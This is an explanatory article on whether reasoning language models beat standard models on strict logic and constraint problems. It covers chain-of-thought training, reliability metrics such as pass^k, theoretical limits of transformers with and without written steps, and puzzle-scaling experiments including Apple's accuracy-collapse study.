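# Are reasoning models more reliable than standard language models on strict logic and constraint problems?

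## The two kinds of model, strict problems, and what reliable means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, developers have offered two kinds. A standard model answers at once or after a short explanation. A reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens long, and then answers. The working helps a great deal in competition mathematics and programming. It is hard to establish how much it helps on problems with strict rules, such as logic puzzles, timetables and plans, where one broken rule makes the whole answer wrong. This is partly because people mean different things by "reliable".

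### From direct answers to trained reasoning

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of the randomness, the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on another. Each run takes roughly the same amount of computation, whether the next token is easy or hard to work out. If the first token is the answer, the model has only one run to work it out.

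The obvious remedy is to let the model write some steps first, and theorists have since proved results about how much this can add. An early form was the "scratchpad" of Nye and colleagues, which the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as a forerunner. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) gave the technique its name. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes as text on the way to an answer. The paper's prompts placed a handful of worked examples, usually eight, before each question. In its illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example before the question gave only an answer. When the example included its steps, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

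On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gained nothing from it. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the worked examples later turned out to be optional, since the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to prompt the steps.

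Wei and colleagues also tested why it worked. Scores barely changed when the model printed a row of dots, which used extra tokens without writing out any steps, or when it gave the steps after the answer. The gain therefore seems to come from what the steps contain and from writing them before the answer. The team then read 50 chains from a Google model called LaMDA that had ended in a wrong answer. They judged 46% almost correct, apart from a minor mistake such as a calculator error or one missing step, but in a strict problem an answer with a small mistake still counts as wrong, just as nonsense would.

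A standard model given such a prompt is still a standard model. It writes steps because of the prompt, and it usually writes only a few.

OpenAI changed the training for its o1 model, which came out in preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) outlines the method, which applies reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the chain of thought itself. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, the standard model GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time to write before answering. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary.

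A fuller recipe arrived in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text. For each training question they sampled 16 complete outputs, working and answer together. For a maths question, a simple program compared each final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (A second reward covered format.) The training algorithm then scored each output relative to its group:

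A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the high-scoring outputs, including their working, a little more likely and the low-scoring ones a little less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the question contributes nothing to training.

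This first model, R1-Zero, was not shown how to reason, but its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its written reasoning grew longer and began to include checks, reversals and alternative approaches. R1, whose training also included examples of readable reasoning and further rounds, reached 79.8%.

The logic portion of R1's training data held 15,000 questions, including Zebra-type puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house. R1 had therefore practised on a type of puzzle that researchers also use to test models. The mathematics portion left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so R1's accuracy reward depended on the final answer, whether or not the steps leading to it were sound.

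Many current models are hybrids that can work as either kind. They have a setting for how much they write before answering, which vendors call thinking or reasoning effort. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max". A hybrid counts as a reasoning model when its reasoning phase is on and as a standard model when it is off.

This gives researchers a cleaner experiment than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, where any other difference between the two models gets mixed in with the effect of the reasoning. They can run one hybrid twice, with thinking on and then off, or compare two models built on the same base, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1. But a hybrid with thinking off still has the weights that reasoning training changed. V3 and R1 differ in all their training after the shared base, including those 15,000 logic questions, and the base had already been trained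 on a good deal of worked reasoning from the web. The on/off comparison is better evidence about what the written steps do, while the same-base comparison is better for judging the whole training package.

The on/off comparison is also becoming impossible for many of the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request tries to disable thinking, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, though the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 lets users disable it at high effort or below. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting for reasoning effort, while GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also don't let users turn thinking off, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Researchers can compare low effort with high effort on such models, but they can't test them without reasoning.

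### A strict problem, solved in full

In a constraint problem, the solver must choose values or actions that satisfy every stated rule, and gets no credit for satisfying only most of them. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe live in three houses in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from the left, with one person in each house.

1. Ana does not live in house 1.
2. Ben does not live in house 2.
3. Chloe does not live in house 3.
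4. Chloe lives somewhere to the left of Ben.

Clue 4 puts someone to Ben's left, so he cannot be in house 1. Clue 2 rules out house 2, which leaves him house 3. Ana cannot be in house 1, so she has house 2, and Chloe gets house 1. Clue 3 holds as well. With only six possible arrangements, it is easy to check that nothing else works:

| House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | Clues broken |
|---|---|---|---|
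| Ana | Ben | Chloe | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ana | Chloe | Ben | 1 |
| Ben | Ana | Chloe | 3, 4 |
| Ben | Chloe | Ana | 4 |
| Chloe | Ana | Ben | none |
| Chloe | Ben | Ana | 2 |

Three of the five wrong arrangements satisfy three of the four clues, so partial credit would give each of them 75%. One of these, the fourth row, has Ben, Chloe and Ana in that order, which puts every person in the wrong house. Partial credit makes no sense here because an answer can score 75% without placing anyone correctly.

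The order of the deduction matters too. The deduction settled house 3 first and house 1 last, but an answer written from left to right begins with house 1. A model that answers at once therefore has to commit first to the name that depends on all the others. This is fairly easy with six possible arrangements, but the number grows quickly. Ten people can be arranged in ten houses in 3,628,800 ways. The classic Zebra puzzle, with five houses and five properties to place (nationality, colour, pet and so on), has about 25 billion combinations.

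Satisfiability, or SAT, is the same kind of problem stripped of its story. The variables can be true or false, and the problem is to decide whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. Take this one, with four clauses:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or z) and (not x or not z)

The first clause requires x or y to be true. In either case, the second or third clause forces z to be true. The fourth clause then makes x false, so y must be true. These values satisfy all four clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fifth clause, (not z), makes the formula unsatisfiable, meaning that no choice of values works. The house puzzle can be written in this form with nine variables, such as "Ana lives in house 1".

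A solver is a conventional program that searches systematically for a solution, for instance by trying a value, working out what follows, and going back when it reaches a contradiction. A complete solver's search covers every possibility, so it can also prove that no solution exists.

A checker tests a proposed solution or proof against the rules without having to find it. For the houses, it checks one row of the table against the four clues.

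Soundness means never accepting a wrong solution, and completeness means always finding a solution when one exists. Neither a standard model nor a reasoning model guarantees either property when working alone, so people have to measure its reliability.

### Four things reliable can mean

Most published scores are averages. Researchers give a model a set of problems and report the percentage it answers correctly, as with the AIME figures above. An average doesn't show whether a model that solved a problem once would solve it again.

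Two measures with similar names deal with repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. It comes from work on code-writing models, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains how to estimate it without bias. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which should handle the same request properly every time.

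If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the formulas are short:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The same model can look nearly perfect or rather unreliable depending on which metric a paper reports. If a model is right 90% of the time, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, but its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and its pass^8 is 43%.

If a checker will reject wrong answers, pass@k is a fair guide to what the whole system can do, but pass^k is more relevant to someone who acts on the first answer. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt, 83% with the majority answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000, which gives an idea of how much selecting among attempts can improve the result.

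The independence assumption may not hold, however. Suppose two models both average 90%. The first solves each problem on 90% of attempts, so its pass^4 is 66%. The second always solves the same 90% of problems and never solves the rest, so its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 90%. Retrying helps the first model a lot but doesn't help the second. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that when attempts share some hidden source of variation, pass^k is at least p^k and usually higher. Differences in task difficulty have this effect across a benchmark, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats such differences between tasks as central to reading benchmark results.

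The effect can be large. In the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt. If all tasks were equally hard for the model, pass^8 would be 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%. The measured pass^8 was about 25%, so the model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others. Yao and colleagues therefore estimated pass^k for each task, then averaged the results. If c of n runs succeed on a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For example, nine successes in ten runs give a pass^4 of 126/210, or 60%.

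Models newer than GPT-4o still show this gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on families of four closely related, elementary prompts. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and could get at least one success in every family, but they got a whole family right only 85.8% of the time on average. I would not apply that figure to logic puzzles, because the study chose prompts that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual perception.

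A model can also solve every puzzle with three houses and fail on puzzles with six. Its average score then depends on how many large puzzles the test contains. On a set of 80 small puzzles and 20 large ones, a model that solves all the small ones and none of the large ones scores 80%, which is no use to someone who has only large puzzles to solve. Claims about reliability on constraint problems therefore need to state the problem size.

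Some problems have no solution. If we add a fifth clue to the house puzzle, that Ana and Chloe are not neighbours, it rules out the last remaining row of the table, and the right answer is that no arrangement works. Checking a proposed arrangement is quick, but showing that there is no solution requires a proof, which here is the table with all six rows struck out. The answer without the proof is also easy to guess. On a test where half the formulas are unsatisfiable, random guessing scores 50% on average. A reward like R1's, which depends only on the final answer, is the same whether a correct answer came from an exhaustive search or a lucky guess. It may still encourage exhaustive search, since that is one way to get the final answer right more often.

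## What theory and small trained models show about writing out steps

An exhaustive search takes many steps, and a model that answers at once must do them all inside the network. Mathematics can partly show how many steps fit there, because nearly all large language models share one design, the transformer. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer processes every token of the text at the same time, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. A model that gives its answer in the next token therefore has the same number of rounds to combine the clues, however many clues there are.

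Computer scientists have proved theorems about what such a network can work out with and without written steps. These theorems apply to a network with the best possible parameters, which training may never find. So other researchers train models on a single kind of puzzle, where they know exactly which examples were in the training data.

### Answering in a single pass

Suppose Ana is coming to dinner. If Ana comes, Ben comes, and if Ben comes, Chloe comes. The rules continue for fifty lines in shuffled order, and the question is whether Zoe comes. A person would follow the links one at a time. A transformer can use fewer rounds, because one layer can join many pairs of neighbouring links at once, but no known method works in a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length.

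The problems that a fixed number of rounds can solve form a class called TC0. Formally, it is defined by circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates. As the input grows, the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the depth of the circuit must stay constant. TC0 includes nontrivial problems such as multiplying two long numbers.

A transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC0, the class solvable by polynomial-size circuits with constant depth and majority gates. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in earlier work, and their 2023 paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, starts from that result. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains how such proofs work. Each operation inside a layer is turned into a small circuit, and the circuits are then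 joined layer by layer. The depth stays constant because the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. The majority gates are needed because attention averages over the whole text. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network get slightly more precise as the text gets longer. If their precision stays constant, the network can't even solve every problem in TC0.

For transformers too, checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. A shallow circuit can test all the clauses of a logical formula in parallel, so a wide enough transformer could in principle check an assignment in one pass, but finding one that satisfies the formula seems to need sequential steps.

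### What the written steps add

A transformer reads the tokens it has already written as input, and Merrill and Sabharwal used this to make one imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each token the transformer writes stands for one step of the machine and records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved.

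The awkward part is reading the tape, because the transformer hasn't got one. At each step, it has to reconstruct the current cell from the tokens so far:

1. Add up all the earlier head movements, which gives the head's position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in the same position.
3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

A fixed number of layers can do all of this, so t steps of the machine cost t written tokens. If t(n) is the number of written steps allowed for an input of length n, the result is

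TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right.

Here TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can decide in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) is the class that a transformer can decide with t(n) written tokens. If t(n) can be any polynomial, such as n² or n³, both ends of the formula become P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

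Two other papers reached similar conclusions in different ways. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that written steps let a transformer carry out dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that T written steps are enough for a transformer to evaluate any circuit with T gates.

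### What this means for satisfiability

The four-clause formula in the previous section had two variables in each clause, which makes it a 2-SAT problem. A clause such as (x or y) is equivalent to two rules, "if not x, then y" and "if not y, then x". Drawing each rule as an arrow turns the formula into a graph. With the fifth clause, (not z), the graph has a path from "not z" to "not y" to x to z, and an arrow from z back to "not z". Either value of z therefore implies the opposite value, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In general, a 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the graph has paths from some variable to its negation and back, so checking satisfiability means searching for paths in a graph.

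Horn-SAT is the version with rules like those of the dinner party, where one or more facts together imply another. Solving it means drawing every conclusion that follows until nothing new appears or there is a contradiction. 3-SAT allows three variables in each clause without that restriction. It is NP-complete, which means a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

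| Problem | Answer in one pass | Polynomially many written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2-SAT | Not in general, unless L = NL | Enough |
| Horn-SAT | Not in general, unless TC0 = P | Enough |
| 3-SAT | Not in general, unless TC0 = NP | Enough only if P = NP |

L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, and NL is the class it could solve with the same memory if it could also guess. Almost all experts think that every "unless" condition in the table is false, but nobody had proved it when these papers appeared. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed TC0 = P as an open question in August 2026. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) draws the same conclusions about the three problems and adds that these are worst-case results, which reveal little about average formulas.

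A related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis of 1999, held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted it (Voss, 2026, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*). Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables, so it makes no difference to any puzzle that someone could write down. P ≠ NP remains unproved. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture in algebra (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

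If P ≠ NP, conventional solvers share the limit in the 3-SAT row, since none can handle every large formula in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't rule out success at any particular size. A formula with 10 variables has only 1,024 possible assignments, which a model could write out and check. With 50 variables there are about 10^15, and both the model and the solver need a more efficient method than brute force.

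The positive results also have caveats. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised kind of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. A 2026 proof cited by Kolaitis and Sengupta weakened this objection by showing that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can imitate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as necessary. The length of the chain is a more practical worry. For a 1,000-token puzzle, n³ steps would be a billion tokens.

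### How long the chain has to be

According to the same theory, a short explanation adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length (roughly 10 steps for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million), the transformer still can't find routes through directed graphs in general, assuming L ≠ NL. They knew of no concrete reasoning problem where that few steps would help. This matters for standard models, which often write only a few sentences before answering. If their explanations stay about the same length as the puzzles grow, there is no theoretical reason to expect them to be enough for the larger ones.

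Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved firmer lower bounds for some problems in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They studied transformers in which attention picks out a single earlier position. Deciding whether a string of n bits has an odd or even number of ones takes these models a number of written steps at least proportional to n. Deciding whether one point in a directed graph without loops can be reached from another takes at least on the order of |E| log |V| steps, where |E| is the number of arrows and |V| the number of points, according to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026). The minimum number of steps therefore about doubles when a puzzle of this kind has twice as many arrows.

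Real models use softmax attention, which averages over many positions, so the bounds don't automatically apply to them. The odd-or-even problem is in TC0, so in principle a softmax transformer could solve it in one pass. But Amiri and colleagues point to experiments in which transformers still needed written steps to solve it.

### When one wrong step spoils the answer

A chain of steps that is long enough to solve a problem in theory must still be correct. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps are correct with probability p^n, the same rule as for pass^k.

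The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example because the number of moves is known exactly. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With k disks, the shortest solution takes 2^k − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has about a 36% chance (0.999^1023) of completing all of them without an error.

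| Chance that each move is right | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

Adding one disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. In the middle row, accuracy falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero within a few disks, although the model's error rate per move stays the same. When models fail on long puzzles, a sharp drop in accuracy as the puzzles grow is therefore not enough to show that they have reached a limit of their reasoning. To finish ten disks 90% of the time, a model can make only about one wrong move in 9,700.

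The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, most obviously because a model can correct itself. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten wrong steps before they do harm, a 99.9% success rate per step works like 99.99%, and the chance of success on ten disks rises from 36% to 90%. Reasoning training seems to encourage self-correction, since R1-Zero's written reasoning came to include checks and reversals.

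A wrong step can also lead to more errors, because it stays in the text and the model reads it as input for all the later steps. These later errors matter in a written search, where the model might otherwise have gone back and recovered, but not in a list of moves that has to be perfect, because the first mistake has already ruined the run. Length can also cause errors by itself if the model gets less accurate as the text grows. If the rate of right moves fell from 99.9% in the first half of the ten-disk puzzle to 99.8% in the second, the chance of a perfect run would drop from 36% to about 22%.

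Wrong steps can also cluster in a few runs, much as failures can cluster on a few problems. If a model makes no mistakes in 90% of its runs and gets 1% of the moves wrong in the rest, it gets 99.9% of moves right on average, but it succeeds at least 90% of the time, far more than the formula predicts.

### Whether models learn what they could compute

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) provides the clearest match between theorem and experiment. It proves limits on the accuracy of any transformer, however it is trained, when it can't use the content of its chain of written steps. The experiments used "word problems" of finite groups, such as following a long series of swaps among a few cups and giving the final order. Small transformers trained from scratch got every answer right at every length when they had a chain, and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Without a chain, accuracy dropped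 to the predicted ceiling once the input was too long for the number of layers. Open-weight reasoning models also fell back to the baseline without their chains, so the result isn't confined to small networks.

That is a favourable case, with one simple operation to repeat. An influential earlier study, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), had much less encouraging results. It tested the models of the time on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a dynamic programming problem, and accuracy fell steeply as the problems needed more and deeper steps. After further training on such problems, GPT-3 did well on sizes like those in its training but failed on larger ones. Hazra and colleagues summarise the finding as models memorising single steps without being able to put them together. None of the models had o1-style reasoning training, so the results don't describe current systems,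 but researchers still use the method of training on small problems and testing on larger ones.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, applied it to logic on a large scale. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof or a failed search written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One group of models learned to say directly whether a statement was true or false, while the other learned to write out the search first. Both groups trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were then tested on statements with longer proofs. The models were existing language models (Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3) that the researchers trained further, unlike the networks in *Ceiling of a Task*.

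The statements came in four families. The first allowed all the logical connectives, and the second allowed only "if … then". A statement in the third was true if an item appeared in a list. The fourth was about pigeons that may each use only certain holes. A statement in this family is true exactly when every allowed arrangement puts at least one listed pair of pigeons in the same hole, so deciding whether it is true means solving a constraint problem.

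| Statements | Direct verdict | Written search first | Searches that never reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "if … then" | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Item in a list | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeons and holes | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

These scores are for Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, except on the pigeonhole problems, where the model had 7 billion. Writing out the search raised scores on the first two families, which have many different statements and mostly short proofs. It lowered scores on the two families with little variety, and lowered them sharply on the pigeonhole problems, which have the longest proofs. Half of the pigeonhole searches reached the 32,000-token limit without a verdict. Among those that finished, only about 72% of the verdicts were right, which is still lower than with direct answers.

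I would be careful with the size of these gaps, because most of the test statements were false. In the "if … then" family, 99% of the training statements were true but 86% of the test statements were false, and the direct models mostly kept answering "true". If true and false statements count equally, the advantage of writing out steps shrinks from 42 points to between 7 and 11. The direct models' lead on the pigeon statements survives the same correction. Always answering "false" would have beaten both groups there, since 87% of the test statements were false, but the direct models weren't doing that. They recognised all the true statements and 81% of the false ones.

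Writing out a proof at test time can raise or lower accuracy, apart from any benefit of having trained on proofs. To separate the two effects, Tong and colleagues took models that had already learned to write proofs and trained some of them to give only the verdict. On the statements with all connectives, these models had a median accuracy of 69%, against 82% for those that still wrote proofs. On lists and pigeons, giving only the verdict again worked better, although the pigeon test used a very small model and its results varied a lot between runs.

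A correct verdict was also weak evidence of a correct proof. Tong and colleagues checked a sample of the written searches in Lean, 100 from each family. In the "if … then" family, 59 verdicts were correct, but only 23 searches were correct throughout. The model declared 37 statements true but validly proved only one of them. All 52 valid proofs in the sample came with correct verdicts, but a reader couldn't have identified those proofs from the verdicts alone.

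Tong and colleagues looked for an explanation of why a long search would hurt on exactly the problems that seem to need it, using one-layer transformers trained from scratch on a much simpler task. The symbols form B separate chains of D symbols each, and the model has to decide whether two symbols belong to the same chain. As B grew, direct answers to longer-range questions got worse in proportion to 1/B², while models that listed the whole chain first stayed accurate. Increasing D instead favored direct answers. The greatest D that a direct model could learn grew in proportion to the width of the network, but with a written list it grew only with the square root of the width, so handling chains twice as long required a network four times as wide.

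Their explanation is that the relevant fact, whether one symbol appears among the others, makes up a smaller share of a longer list. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong and Çakar's summary of the work, describes this as long traces diluting the needed information. The explanation fits the small task well. I find it less convincing for the pigeon problem, because the most visible failure there was searches that never ended, and the paper itself doesn't claim that the two failures have the same cause.

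### The one-move puzzle that a good solver failed

The models in these studies were tested on problems longer than those in training. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, found a failure on easy problems. He trained a small GPT from scratch on a million examples of the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each example was a scrambled board followed by the moves a conventional algorithm used to solve it.

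The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards (99.9%), all but two of them with exactly the algorithm's moves. There are over ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised the answers. One solution Bhatia shows took 88 moves. If that length is typical, the model made a fatal mistake about once in 130,000 moves, far better than any row of the Hanoi table.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move away from being solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence gave no sign of the mistakes.

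The training data explain this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million examples would probably include none. The model had learned to continue solutions that began from well-scrambled boards, and its training had not prepared it for a board that was nearly solved at the start. This means the p^n calculation has no single p, since the same model made almost no errors on one kind of board and failed within a few moves on another. An average over random boards would not have revealed this difference.

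### Whether the steps have to make sense

*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested whether written steps help because they are correct steps of a method. The team trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned to write only the final path. Others learned to write the trace of A*, a standard search algorithm whose steps a program can check, before the path. Another group trained on data that paired each maze with a trace from a different maze.

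Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote invalid traces before correct paths. Models trained on irrelevant traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better on types of maze they hadn't seen.

This looks hard to reconcile with *Ceiling of a Task*, where erasing the chain destroyed the answer, or with Wei and colleagues' finding that a row of dots didn't help. I think the tasks account for some of the difference. A path through a maze is itself a written series of moves, so even a model with a useless trace can work step by step as it writes the path. In cup-swapping problems, the answer is short, so all the intermediate steps have to be in the chain. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that for such problems, the tokens of a chain that beats the ceiling have to build on one another, though people needn't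 be able to read them. Wei and colleagues also only prompted an already trained model with dots and didn't train it to use them. Still, *Beyond Semantics* shows that better answers after training on traces are not evidence that the model is carrying out the algorithm in the traces.

### From small models to large ones

The models in these experiments learned from one kind of puzzle, mostly by imitating fixed examples, whereas large reasoning models learn from a great deal of text about puzzles, including easy ones, worked solutions and programs that solve them. Adding a few easy boards to the million training boards might fix the one-move failure Bhatia found. A large model may have similar gaps, but nobody has a description of its training data that would let them calculate where those gaps are, as Bhatia could for the small model.

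Imitation also differs from the reinforcement learning behind R1. Tong and colleagues' models had to reproduce one search, including its dead ends, with the alternatives always in the same order. A model rewarded for right answers could settle on a shorter method, or learn to stop. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) studies this in a small setting, where a one-layer transformer has to follow links in a chain. Many strategies earn a high reward, from following the chain directly to taking long, inefficient routes, and whether the transformer learns to reason at all depends on the training data. The proof can't show how often the training of large models meets that condition.

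The pigeon results also don't show that a current reasoning model would do better on constraint problems if it answered at once. Both groups of models in that study were trained specifically to give a yes-or-no verdict, which a direct model can guess from surface patterns. Those patterns help much less when the answer is a timetable or a filled-in logic grid. Of the findings here, only the limit on what a model can do in a single pass holds for models of any size, and it applies only when problems become too large for the network's depth. Researchers have to find that point for a large model on a particular kind of puzzle by testing it on bigger puzzles.

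## Puzzles of rising size and the dispute over collapse

Researchers usually do this by giving a model larger and larger versions of the same puzzle until it fails. In the best-known experiment of this type, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) found that reasoning models could solve larger puzzles than standard models could, but that both kinds scored zero once the puzzles grew large enough. The paper called this an accuracy collapse. Critics soon replied that the answers were too long to write out and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Apple's November 2025 revision drops the unsolvable puzzles and answers several other objections.

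### Apple's experiment

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because mathematics scores were ambiguous. On MATH-500, standard models did about as well as reasoning models when both could use the same total number of tokens. Reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME exam, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam. This could mean that they have a real advantage on harder problems. But people scored better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so it may not have been harder, and the lead may have grown because the older questions had leaked into the training data. With puzzles, researchers can change the size of a problem and keep the rules the same.

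| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs and a boat for two |
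| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

A simulator played through each answer and failed it if any move was illegal, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and filtered out answers that ignored the required format. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model. All these models date from late 2024 or early 2025.

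A score of zero on 25 answers doesn't prove that a model can never succeed, because a model that succeeds 11% of the time would fail all 25 in about one test out of 20.

### Equal numbers of tokens

A reasoning model writes far more per answer than a standard model, so it might do better just because it uses more tokens. To account for this, Shojaee and colleagues compared pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) at equal token budgets. If a reasoning model needs 20,000 tokens per attempt and a standard model needs 1,000, the standard model gets 20 attempts for each one by the reasoning model. At least one of those 20 will be right 88% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, but only 2% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. This method favors standard models, since a user without a checker couldn't pick the right answer out of the 20.

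The results, averaged over the four puzzles, depended on puzzle size. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models scored higher, even though the standard models had extra attempts. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero at every budget.

The middle regime is good evidence for reasoning models, although the paper's title emphasizes the collapse. If many short attempts don't find a solution and one long attempt often does, then the long chain, or the training behind it, adds something that repeated short attempts don't. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

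### Near the point of collapse

The number of thinking tokens rose as the puzzles grew, then fell around the size where accuracy collapsed. The fall was sharpest in OpenAI's o3-mini, which the team tested alongside the two pairs, and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most runs ended well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a basic limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

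Training is another possible explanation. In the method behind R1, a question that the model gets wrong on every attempt contributes nothing to training, so training would not have rewarded longer reasoning on puzzles far beyond the model's ability. Apple's results fit either explanation because the researchers did not control how much the models wrote.

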